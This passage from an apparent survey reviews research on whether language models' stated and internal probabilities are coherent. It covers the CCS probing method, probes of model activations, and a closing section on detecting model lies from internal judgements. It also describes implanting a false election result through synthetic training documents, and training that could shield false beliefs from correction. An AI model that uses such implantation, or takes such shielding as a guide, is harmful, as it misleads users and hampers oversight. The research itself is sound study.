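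A model can also be calibrated and coherent without knowing anything about which answer is correct. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, consider questions with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. A system that always assigns probability 1/3 to "The label is X" and 2/3 to "The label is not X" passes all their tests of coherence. It is also calibrated, because one third of the "is" statements and two thirds of the "is not" statements are true.

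### What a stated probability reports

Most tests of coherence use the probabilities that models write in their answers, because outside researchers cannot record the activations of most frontier models. The results are therefore evidence about a model's internal judgements only if its answers accurately reflect them.

Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects an internal state. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models store a confidence in the activations next to an answer and retrieve it when asked, and this confidence reflects more than how probable the words of the answer were. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in Gemma 4 31B, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct.

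The probability a model states can lose or distort information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with a separately calibrated measure and concluded that each captures only part of a richer internal state. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes on a forecasting model's activations gave better-calibrated probabilities than the model's own statements. Calibration measures how well probabilities match outcomes, so a better-calibrated probe may not match the model's credence more closely. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the directions for calibration and for stated confidence are at right angles in the activations. If so, a model's stated confidence could change without any change in the better-calibrated signal.

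If two stated probabilities contradict each other, the model's judgements may therefore conflict, or the model may have reported compatible judgements badly.

### Complements and conjunctions

Models from 2024 often violated the laws of probability in simple tests. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested models on uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, along with each claim's negation, a more specific version and a more general one. The probabilities a model gives a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but GPT-4o's total was off by more than 10 percentage points in 59% of cases, and that of the much smaller Llama 3 8B in 94%. GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability only 66% of the time, although the test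 also counted equal probabilities as failures. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference on average.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfied the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule in English, while Mistral Large broke it 10% of the time. Another test checked whether a probability rose or fell as it should when a quantity in the question increased, and all five models gave probabilities that moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. Psychology experiments have made the conjunction rule famous, so models may have learned to recognise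 questions about it without becoming coherent in general.

Li and colleagues examined how much the result depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In most items, the label described whether one sentence followed from another ("entailment"), contradicted it, or did neither. For each label, they asked one question about whether it applied and another about whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

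They compared Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight model that they ran without letting it reason first. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the chance of "yes" as its next word and from the number it wrote when asked for a probability.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both questions | "Yes" to both questions |
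|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |
| Qwen, next word | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |

Measured by its next-word predictions, Qwen gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42, although the two should sum to 1. Qwen undervalued the complement even more when the question named the other two labels instead of using "not", so that word was not the main cause. When Qwen stated a probability as a number, it erred in the opposite direction and tended to accept both a statement and its negation. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how the probabilities are obtained and not only from the model's underlying judgement.

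Jev came closest to the rule but was not coherent. When asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Its answers varied too little when identical questions were repeated to explain its errors.

### Questions with two steps

To answer a question such as "Where was the director of this film born?", a model must identify the director and then recall where that person was born. Matta and colleagues reasoned that a model should be at least as confident about the second step, once it knows who the director is, as about the whole question. They tested this on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, estimating its confidence by sampling 16 answers to each question and measuring how many agreed. By this measure, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step in 31% of cases.

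When the model stated its confidence as a number, the violation rate fell to 4.9%, but only because it gave almost everything a confidence near 1. A confidence of 1 in the whole question and in both of its steps breaks no rule, since 1 × 1 = 1. On another set of questions, the same habit made the stated confidences in rival answers to the same question add up to about 6 on average, when they should add up to at most 1.

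Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation in the sampled answers may occur because the model's credences are incoherent or because the frequency of an answer does not match the model's credence in it. Some violations may also be compatible with coherent credences. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Ann directed a film and is 90% confident that the director was born in Paris. The researchers then tell it that the director was Bea, about whom it knows little, and its confidence in its best answer falls to 30%. They would count this as a violation, but the two confidences concern different people's birthplaces and can be coherent together. The 31% therefore probably overstates how often the model was incoherent.

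### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a rule that links several judgements about the same event. This is the law of total probability, which holds for any number of possibilities and not only for a premise and its negation:

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X given z)

Here X is an event, and z stands for each possible state of something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful or careless.

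In one item, three invented sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The text states that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and it gives each source's track record. One source, the *Vigoum Gazette*, reports that the plant will stay open. From this information, the probability that the *Gazette* is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore:

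0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for these five probabilities in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. One was the probability of closure. Two were the probabilities that the *Gazette* was careful and that it was careless, and two were the probabilities of closure in each case. The last four answers can be combined to calculate the probability of closure indirectly, and a coherent model's direct answer would equal the result.

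He measured the gap between a model's direct and indirect answers in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). If the direct answer is 0.35 and the indirect answer is 0.307, the gap is about 0.2. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and to fewer points near 0% or 100%.

Other items asked the models to diagnose a faulty machine or to judge claims with several parts, using invented names so that the models could not answer from memory. Most types of item had two versions, one that gave every necessary number and one that used words such as "usually".

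### Unstable answers and conflicting judgements

A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording of a question or because its judgements conflict. To separate these causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the gaps for an item are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, they average zero and look like noise. If they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is 0.2, and rewording the question does not remove the conflict. He estimated the size of the persistent part as follows:

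(persistent gap)² = average over items of (mean gap)² − (noise variance)/3

The last term corrects for the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. If every item had gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the noise variance would be 0.01, and the persistent gap would be the square root of 0.2² − 0.01/3, or about 0.19.

The next table gives his results for seven models in log-odds, with 95% intervals for the persistent gap. The last column shows the average number of reasoning tokens a model generated before each answer.

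| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Wording noise | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
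| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku had substantial persistent gaps, and GPT-6.1 Sol had a small one. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but far off on a few. Its persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because the persistent measure squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. The two columns also cover different sets of items.

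GLM and Gemini had the same mean gap and similar amounts of noise from wording. On the reworded items, GLM's gaps scattered roughly around zero, while Gemini's scattered around values further from zero, so part of Gemini's incoherence persisted across wordings. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini. A fixed correction would not help Gemini much either, because its persistent gaps varied in size and direction between items. On average, Gemini's direct answers were slightly lower than its indirect ones, while Haiku's were higher.

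All seven models did well on simpler checks. For example, their probabilities for the different states nearly always added up to about 1. Gaps were very small when an item was a calculation with every number supplied, and largest for claims with several parts and verbal evidence, where the mean gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. So a model can pass the test of complements and still be incoherent when it has to combine several uncertain judgements.

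In one unusual failure, DeepSeek answered every part of a problem correctly but got the overall probability wrong. The problem asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek's answers to the parts implied the correct probability, 0.605, but its direct answer was 0.6735. This was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from one production line. DeepSeek apparently answered for those batteries instead of for a randomly chosen one.

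More reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they differ from the others in many ways. Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model and found no relation between the amount of reasoning and the size of the gap.

### How incoherence is related to error

Potash could calculate the right probability for every item, so he could compare a model's incoherence with its error. In every model, direct answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two always rise together. Direct answers with gaps above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large, on average, as those with gaps of at most 0.1. However, GPT-6.1 Sol gave only two answers with gaps above 0.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave only four.

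Part of this relation follows from the arithmetic, as Potash points out. The gap between two answers cannot be larger than the sum of their distances from the truth:

gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the indirect answer

If the gap is 0.5, at least one answer must be wrong by 0.25 or more. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, this alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37. A model's direct and indirect answers probably share some errors, which would lower that figure. We therefore can't say exactly how much of the observed correlation is automatic.

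This relation is still useful because a researcher can calculate the gap without knowing the right answer. But a large gap does not show which answer to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the indirect answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. A small gap does not guarantee accuracy either, since both answers may be wrong by the same amount.

The experiment is small and has a single author. The mean gaps come from 90 items and the persistent gaps from 57, so the intervals are wide. The models did not all use the same reasoning setting, and Gemini helped construct some of the items. For items described in words, the measured error depends partly on the number a model assigns to a word such as "usually", but this does not affect the measure of coherence.

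The models also reasoned before answering, so they could have used the law of total probability to calculate the direct answer. A small gap may therefore show that a model calculates well from a short text, rather than that the credences it formed in training are consistent.

### Sixteen responses from one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder's experiment on kidney disease, the werewolf game and social science examined a different kind of consistency, between a model's responses to a single case. They predicted sixteen responses from one hidden degree of belief, of which three were reports of probability and thirteen were decisions.

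They described most of the decisions in three equivalent ways. In the first, a bet gains 4 points if a patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. In the second, the model should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In the third, failing to screen a patient with the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A consistent model that maximises its expected gain should make the same choice in all three.

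They predicted each decision from the hidden belief z with the following formula:

log-odds of choosing the action = α + β × log-odds of z

The constants α and β describe how a model responds to a given question, and β must be positive so that a stronger belief never makes the matching action less likely. For the strongest of the nine models, the hidden belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. When fitted to two of the areas, or to two of the three ways of describing a decision, the formula also accurately predicted the strong models' choices in the third.

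Predictions of this kind were much less accurate for weaker models. Gemma 3 4B's choices depended only loosely on the threshold in its instructions, while GPT-5.6 Terra's followed it closely. When weaker models treated a bet differently from an equivalent choice, they often required a higher probability to accept the bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be a reasonable aversion to risk.

A belief that predicts a model's behaviour in this way can still be false or inconsistent with the model's credences in other statements. In one of the werewolf games, a player knows that exactly two of the six other surviving players are werewolves, so the six players' probabilities of being werewolves should add up to 2. If a model gives each player a probability of 0.5, the total is 3. Each 0.5 could still predict all sixteen responses about that player. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief about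 only one player per case, so their method would not detect this inconsistency.

They also found that a model's belief can depend on how it happens to reason. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to the same case. Potash asked his questions in separate conversations, so some of the noise he measured may come from different reasoning in each one. The persistent gaps are harder to explain this way.

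### Testing internal readings for coherence

Researchers would need a model's activations to test whether its internal judgements obey the laws of probability. For closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the developers would have to run the tests or give others access. Potash suggests extending his test to open-weight models that researchers run themselves. They could then record the activations as well.

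They would also need a probe that reads credences on the correct scale. Most truth probes only have to separate true statements from false ones, and a probe can do this perfectly while distorting the credences. Suppose a model's credences about the textile plant are exactly right, but a probe moves every reading halfway towards 0.5. The probe then reads 0.4035 for closure, while its other four readings imply 0.388. The gap is about 0.07 in log-odds, nearly as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's average, although the model is coherent. Testing complements would not reveal the distortion, since the readings for a statement and its negation would still add up to 1.

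Researchers would need to take readings both before and after the model reasons, because reasoning may change its probabilities. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the forecasting model had largely settled on its forecast before it began to reason, but Smolin and Wilder found that reasoning changed the models' probabilities considerably. The probe must also measure the same thing when the prompt adds a supposition, such as that the *Gazette* is careful, and earlier experiments on premises and conversations show that it may not.

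An intervention would test more directly whether the judgements are consistent. Researchers could raise the model's credence that the *Gazette* is careful from 0.258 to 0.5, by changing the state that represents it, and leave the rest of the model's information unchanged. The law of total probability then requires the credence in closure to fall from 0.307 to 0.244. If it stayed at 0.307, either the probe had found a state that the model does not use for this judgement, or the model does not combine its judgements as the law requires.

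## Whether consistency can find or correct a model's judgement

Checking consistency does not require statements labelled true or false, so researchers have tried to use it to find a model's internal judgements and to correct them. The experiments on finding judgements use the activations of mostly open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The work on correcting judgements uses both activations and answers.

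### Contrast-Consistent Search

Training a probe on labels requires statements whose truth people already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They argued that truth satisfies rules of consistency that few other features of a model are likely to satisfy, so a search for a consistent feature should find it.

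Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), writes out each yes-or-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of these texts is correct. They also differ in their last word, which a probe could use to tell them apart. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is correct and a probability p⁻ that the "No" text is. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of:

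loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every probability, so the second term, for confidence, penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
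| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last two rows give opposite answers to the question about cats but have the same loss, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. CCS can therefore divide answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, taking each group as the true one in turn, and kept the higher accuracy. They suggested that statements joined by "and" could identify the true group without labels, since a true statement joined to a false one makes a false statement.

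Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the loss also favours extreme probabilities. If a model's credences are 0.6 in "Yes" and 0.4 in "No", a probe that reads them exactly has a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001. At best, then, CCS can find which answer has the higher credence, but not what that credence is.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions with six models, all much weaker than current ones. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of these sets. On the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

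They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed above 80% when it used the part of the network that reads the question, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it used the part that writes the answer. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual format, rather than the errors, may have caused the drop.

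### Other features that fit the same rules

Features other than truth can also give opposite results for "Yes" and "No". If most people have a view on every question in a set, the feature "most people believe this" marks exactly one answer to each. The feature "true in some other possible world" does too. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that coherence alone cannot separate truth from such features.

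They also ran CCS on LLaMA 30b, pairing simple statements with their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and 50% is the lowest possible score when researchers keep the better of a probe's two orientations. At the last layer, the average reading was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word, even though the researchers had subtracted the averages to prevent this.

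Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, even at random, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss while giving the same answers as h. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, and only one answers every question correctly.

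Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.3 to a pair. Replacing each number p with 1 − p reverses the probe's answer and gives 0.1 and 0.7. The sums, 1.2 and 0.8, are equally far from 1, so the consistency term does not change. The original confidence term does change, because it rewards numbers near 0 but not near 1. They therefore used a corrected version that rewards both equally. With this version, we can reverse a probe's answers on any questions we choose without changing its loss.

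These theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most arbitrary rules, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns in practice, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind.

In one experiment, the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion after each review, which the researchers had chosen at random. CCS accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. A probe trained on labels still predicted this well, so the activations contained the right answer, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word after Alice's name matched the word at the end of the text.

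Another experiment makes this simpler explanation less likely. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers read the activations for a new text on which she had not yet given an opinion. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies but did well on other topics.

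CCS may owe much of its original success to the prominence of the feature it found. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the subtraction step as removing the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which leaves CCS to find the next most prominent one, and in ordinary prompts that may be truth. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method with no consistency term, which takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS, so the consistency rule apparently added little to what the pairs already provided.

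### Narrowing the candidates

One response is to add more constraints. Given two unrelated claims, A and B, and the statement "A and B", there are eight ways to label the three statements true or false. Only four remain if the label of "A and B" must follow from the other two. This rule can exclude majority belief. If 60% of people believe A, 60% believe B and only 30% believe both, the majority accepts each claim but rejects "A and B", which the rule forbids.

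But the four labellings that remain are the four possible worlds, and adding more rules of logic cannot narrow them down. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to matter in practice, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. If the model's own judgements contain contradictions, stricter rules could even favour its representation of a more consistent person's beliefs.

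Labels can rule out possible worlds that logic leaves open. In the example, learning that A is true leaves two of the four worlds, and then learning that B is true leaves one. A model probably has far fewer prominent features than there are possible worlds, so a small number of labels might be enough. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for combining labels with consistency. Many ways of answering questions fit a few labels, and training on the labels alone may select one that fails on new questions. In the paper's theory, training therefore also favours answers with high joint probability under the pretrained model, a property called coherence.

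Methods based on this kind of coherence have matched training on ground-truth labels, according to the same paper. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that has a model label a set of questions, then repairs any contradictions between the labels. It next splits the questions into groups, trains the model on all but one, and uses the newly trained model to relabel the remaining group. Repeating this favours labels that the model can predict from one another.

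These methods can improve a model's answers, but better answers do not show that the methods have found its internal judgement. Repeated errors may also predict one another well. If a model's training text contains a popular myth in many forms, the most coherent set of answers could include the myth unless a label contradicts it. People still have to prepare suitable questions, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

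Researchers could also narrow the candidates by testing which feature the model uses. They could steer activations along the direction that CCS finds and check whether the model's answers change. This would exclude features that the model represents but does not use. But it might not exclude Alice's opinion, because the prompt states that everyone copies her and then asks for the model's view, so the model may well rely on her opinion. Researchers would have to repeat the test in prompts that do not mention her.

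Research from 2025 and 2026 has made some progress in excluding particular rivals. Bao and colleagues report that the direction separating true from false affirmative statements is closer to the general truth direction in more capable models, so confusion over negation may become less of a problem. In the experiments with role-playing models, von Klinski's group trained a probe on labelled examples in which truth conflicted with an instruction, and the probe did not simply track obedience. But such examples can exclude only the rivals that researchers have thought of, and neither result shows that consistency alone can identify a model's own judgement.

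### Recovering probabilities from activations

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, used a rule of probability to look for credences instead of true-or-false labels. They chose questions about dice because the right answers are easy to calculate. For example, they paired a question about the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die with one about the probability of rolling any other number. They trained their method on 1,728 such pairs, using activations from the last layer of Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on events that were not in the training set. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

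The method trains two small networks, an encoder to compress each activation into ten numbers and a decoder to reconstruct the activation from them. It also trains them so that the decoder produces the activation for the partner question when the sign of the first number, z, is reversed and the other nine are unchanged. This pushes the encoder to store in z whatever changes between an event and its complement, and everything else in the other nine numbers.

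The researchers interpret z as log-odds. If z is 1.1, the probability is about 0.75. Reversing the sign gives about 0.25, so the two add up to 1. On real questions the sum is only about 1, because the encoder processes each question separately and may not give exactly opposite numbers. As in CCS, the training objective doesn't determine whether a positive z means that an event is likely or unlikely.

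The table shows Gemma's results on the test questions. Incoherence is the average distance of the sum from 1, and error is the mean squared difference from the true probabilities.

| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with the true probabilities | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, each divided by the sum of its pair | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
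| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Linear probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than Gemma's stated answers but no more accurate. Their error was slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing the stated answers by their sum made them at least as coherent as the recovered probabilities. The linear probe fitted its training questions almost perfectly but failed on new ones, so having labels did not guarantee a useful reading either.

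Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may lose information when they put probabilities into words. The correlation of 0.90 between the recovered and stated probabilities suggests that z is related to whatever produces Gemma's answers. But the method is designed to find a coherent number, so it would tend to return coherent probabilities even if the credences that guide the model's answers were incoherent. The researchers name interventions on the activations as a next step. Until someone carries them out, we can't tell whether the method has recovered Gemma's credences or constructed more coherent ones from the same activations.

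### What enforcing coherence does to accuracy

How researchers enforce coherence also affects accuracy. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to an event and 0.3 to its complement, when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The total squared error is 0.04. Dividing both answers by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the error to 0.045. Subtracting half of the excess from each gives 0.8 and 0.2, the nearest coherent pair, and lowers the error to 0.02. Moving to the nearest coherent pair never increases this error, for the same geometric reason that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score whatever the outcome.

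The guaranteed improvement may be small. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied this kind of correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1, changing the probabilities as little as possible to satisfy every constraint. This removed all inconsistency between forecasts and their negations, but the Brier score improved only from 0.152 to 0.147 (2.8%). Most of the error came from forecasts that were wrong in ways that did not violate the constraints. The paper's own method, which did more than enforce the constraints, improved the score significantly more.

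Letting a model reconsider a question can help more than adjusting the probabilities it gave. When Zhu and colleagues put both questions about an event in the same prompt and let Gemma reason before answering, its probabilities became more coherent and more accurate. This let the model calculate something new, which rescaling its earlier answers could not do.

### Training models to be coherent

Developers could also change the model itself through training. Andrews proposes penalising it by the guaranteed loss that bets could impose on it. This penalty needs no labels, since a computer can generate events with known logical relations and check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with those relations. The questions in each batch should address the model in a single role, because it may reasonably have different credences in different roles.

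Andrews bases the proposal on representation theorems, which give the exact conditions under which a single objective or set of beliefs could explain a set of responses. De Finetti's theorem does this for probabilities, and Sydney Afriat's does it for purchases. For example, if someone buys tea when coffee is cheaper and coffee when tea is cheaper, no fixed ranking of the two can explain both choices. A third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers investments that pay different amounts in different circumstances. It can be used to test whether one set of credences and one attitude to money could together explain all the choices.

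The theorems hold in both directions, so the tests detect any incoherence in the responses collected. If a model's probabilities pass de Finetti's test, for example, those probabilities are coherent. They can still be badly wrong, so Andrews intends the penalties to supplement other training, including training for accuracy.

Some earlier work that Andrews reviews suggests that training can improve coherence. Betz and Richardson found in 2023 that self-training made models trained on artificial data more coherent. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also became more consistent, although they had not trained it for consistency. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training for consistency would improve accuracy. Penalising a model for incoherent stated probabilities might also teach it to report coherent numbers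 without changing its internal judgement, so researchers would need to compare its activations before and after training.

### Asking about related facts

The constraints so far connect a statement with its negation or with other events. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, looked for a looser kind of consistency, between a model's answer to a question and its answers about related facts. They used the answers of open-weight models, not their activations.

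Researchers selected 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). Misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a different mathematician, reduced the model's accuracy across these questions to 33.8%. Giving the same answer 30 times was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would keep it when given misleading context.

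To measure how well a fact fits with the rest of a model's knowledge, they asked about its neighbours, such as other facts about Viana's career. Their score is:

score = c × (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m)^(1/m)

Here c is the share of attempts in which the model answers the original question correctly, and c₁ to c_m are the shares for the m related questions. Suppose a model always answers the original question correctly and answers four related ones correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The product of those four shares is 0.36, and its fourth root gives a score of about 0.77. A single related question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

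Xu and colleagues applied this to 2,000 facts about science, the arts, society and sport, with about eight related questions for each. They took the facts that a model had answered correctly every time and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. In one test, other speakers in the conversation gave a wrong answer or discussed a wrong candidate. In the other, the misleading material came from sources such as blogs or academic papers. The table shows how far accuracy fell.

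| Model | Speakers, low-scoring facts | Speakers, high-scoring facts | Sources, low-scoring facts | Sources, high-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

Under pressure, all four models kept more of their accuracy on facts with well-known neighbours than on facts with lesser-known ones. This difference is useful because the models had seemed equally sure of both groups. But a high score is far from a guarantee that a model will keep its answer, since the models still lost between 11% and 19% of their accuracy on the high-scoring facts. In tests of Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models did not close the gap.

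The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 on 100 facts it did not know. They first taught it the answers, then trained it to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came before the question. Its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. This kind of training makes a model keep whatever answer it has learned, true or false. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use such training to protect false information from correction.

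### Why a well-integrated falsehood passes

The score compares a model's answers with the correct ones, so a false belief gets a low score by definition. A researcher who has the correct answers can therefore find the mistake without checking consistency. Without those answers, the researcher could check only whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

The false result of the Kansas vote would do well on such a test, because the documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant it also described its causes and consequences, such as a six-week abortion ban. The trained model also kept the claim under pressure, as the models Xu and colleagues tested tended to do with facts that had well-known neighbours. A true but isolated fact could look much less secure. Consistency with related answers seems to predict whether a judgement will last, which is different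 from whether it is true.

A falsehood is harder to keep consistent with more distant facts. The implanted documents may not have changed what the model learned earlier about clinics in Kansas, and its answers about them might conflict with a six-week ban. One of the models Slocum's group trained contradicted itself in this way about the false law of gravity. A contradiction between the ban and the clinics would show that something was wrong, but the researcher would still need an election record to find out what.

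Contradictions can at least show where to look for such evidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a system that builds its search queries from pairs of explanations in which a model contradicts itself. When the model was confident but inconsistent, these searches improved fact-checking by up to 12 points out of 100 over a general search. When it was uncertain but consistent, the general search usually worked better, scoring 0.65 against 0.61 on a set of scientific claims. A system that searched only when a model was uncertain or inconsistent would never check a falsehood that the model held confidently and consistently.

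Once outside evidence has corrected one judgement, consistency can help correct others. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that the Kansas amendment passed, 0.8 that a ban followed if it passed, and 0.05 that a ban followed if it failed. Its credence in the ban should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.725. If the official result then shows that the amendment failed, and the model lowers its first credence to 0 and keeps the other two the same, its credence in the ban should fall to 0.05. If it stays at 0.725, the researcher can detect the error without looking up whether Kansas has a ban.

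## What a reading of internal judgement can be relied on for

People might use a reading of a model's internal truth judgement to detect lies or to check facts. They can detect a lie by comparing what the model says with what it judges true. Checking a fact requires the judgement to be correct, and an exact reading does not ensure that. In this section, the evidence on internal states comes from open-weight models, some much larger than those in earlier experiments. The evidence on mistakes that models share comes from their answers, including those of commercial models.

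### Lies and mistakes

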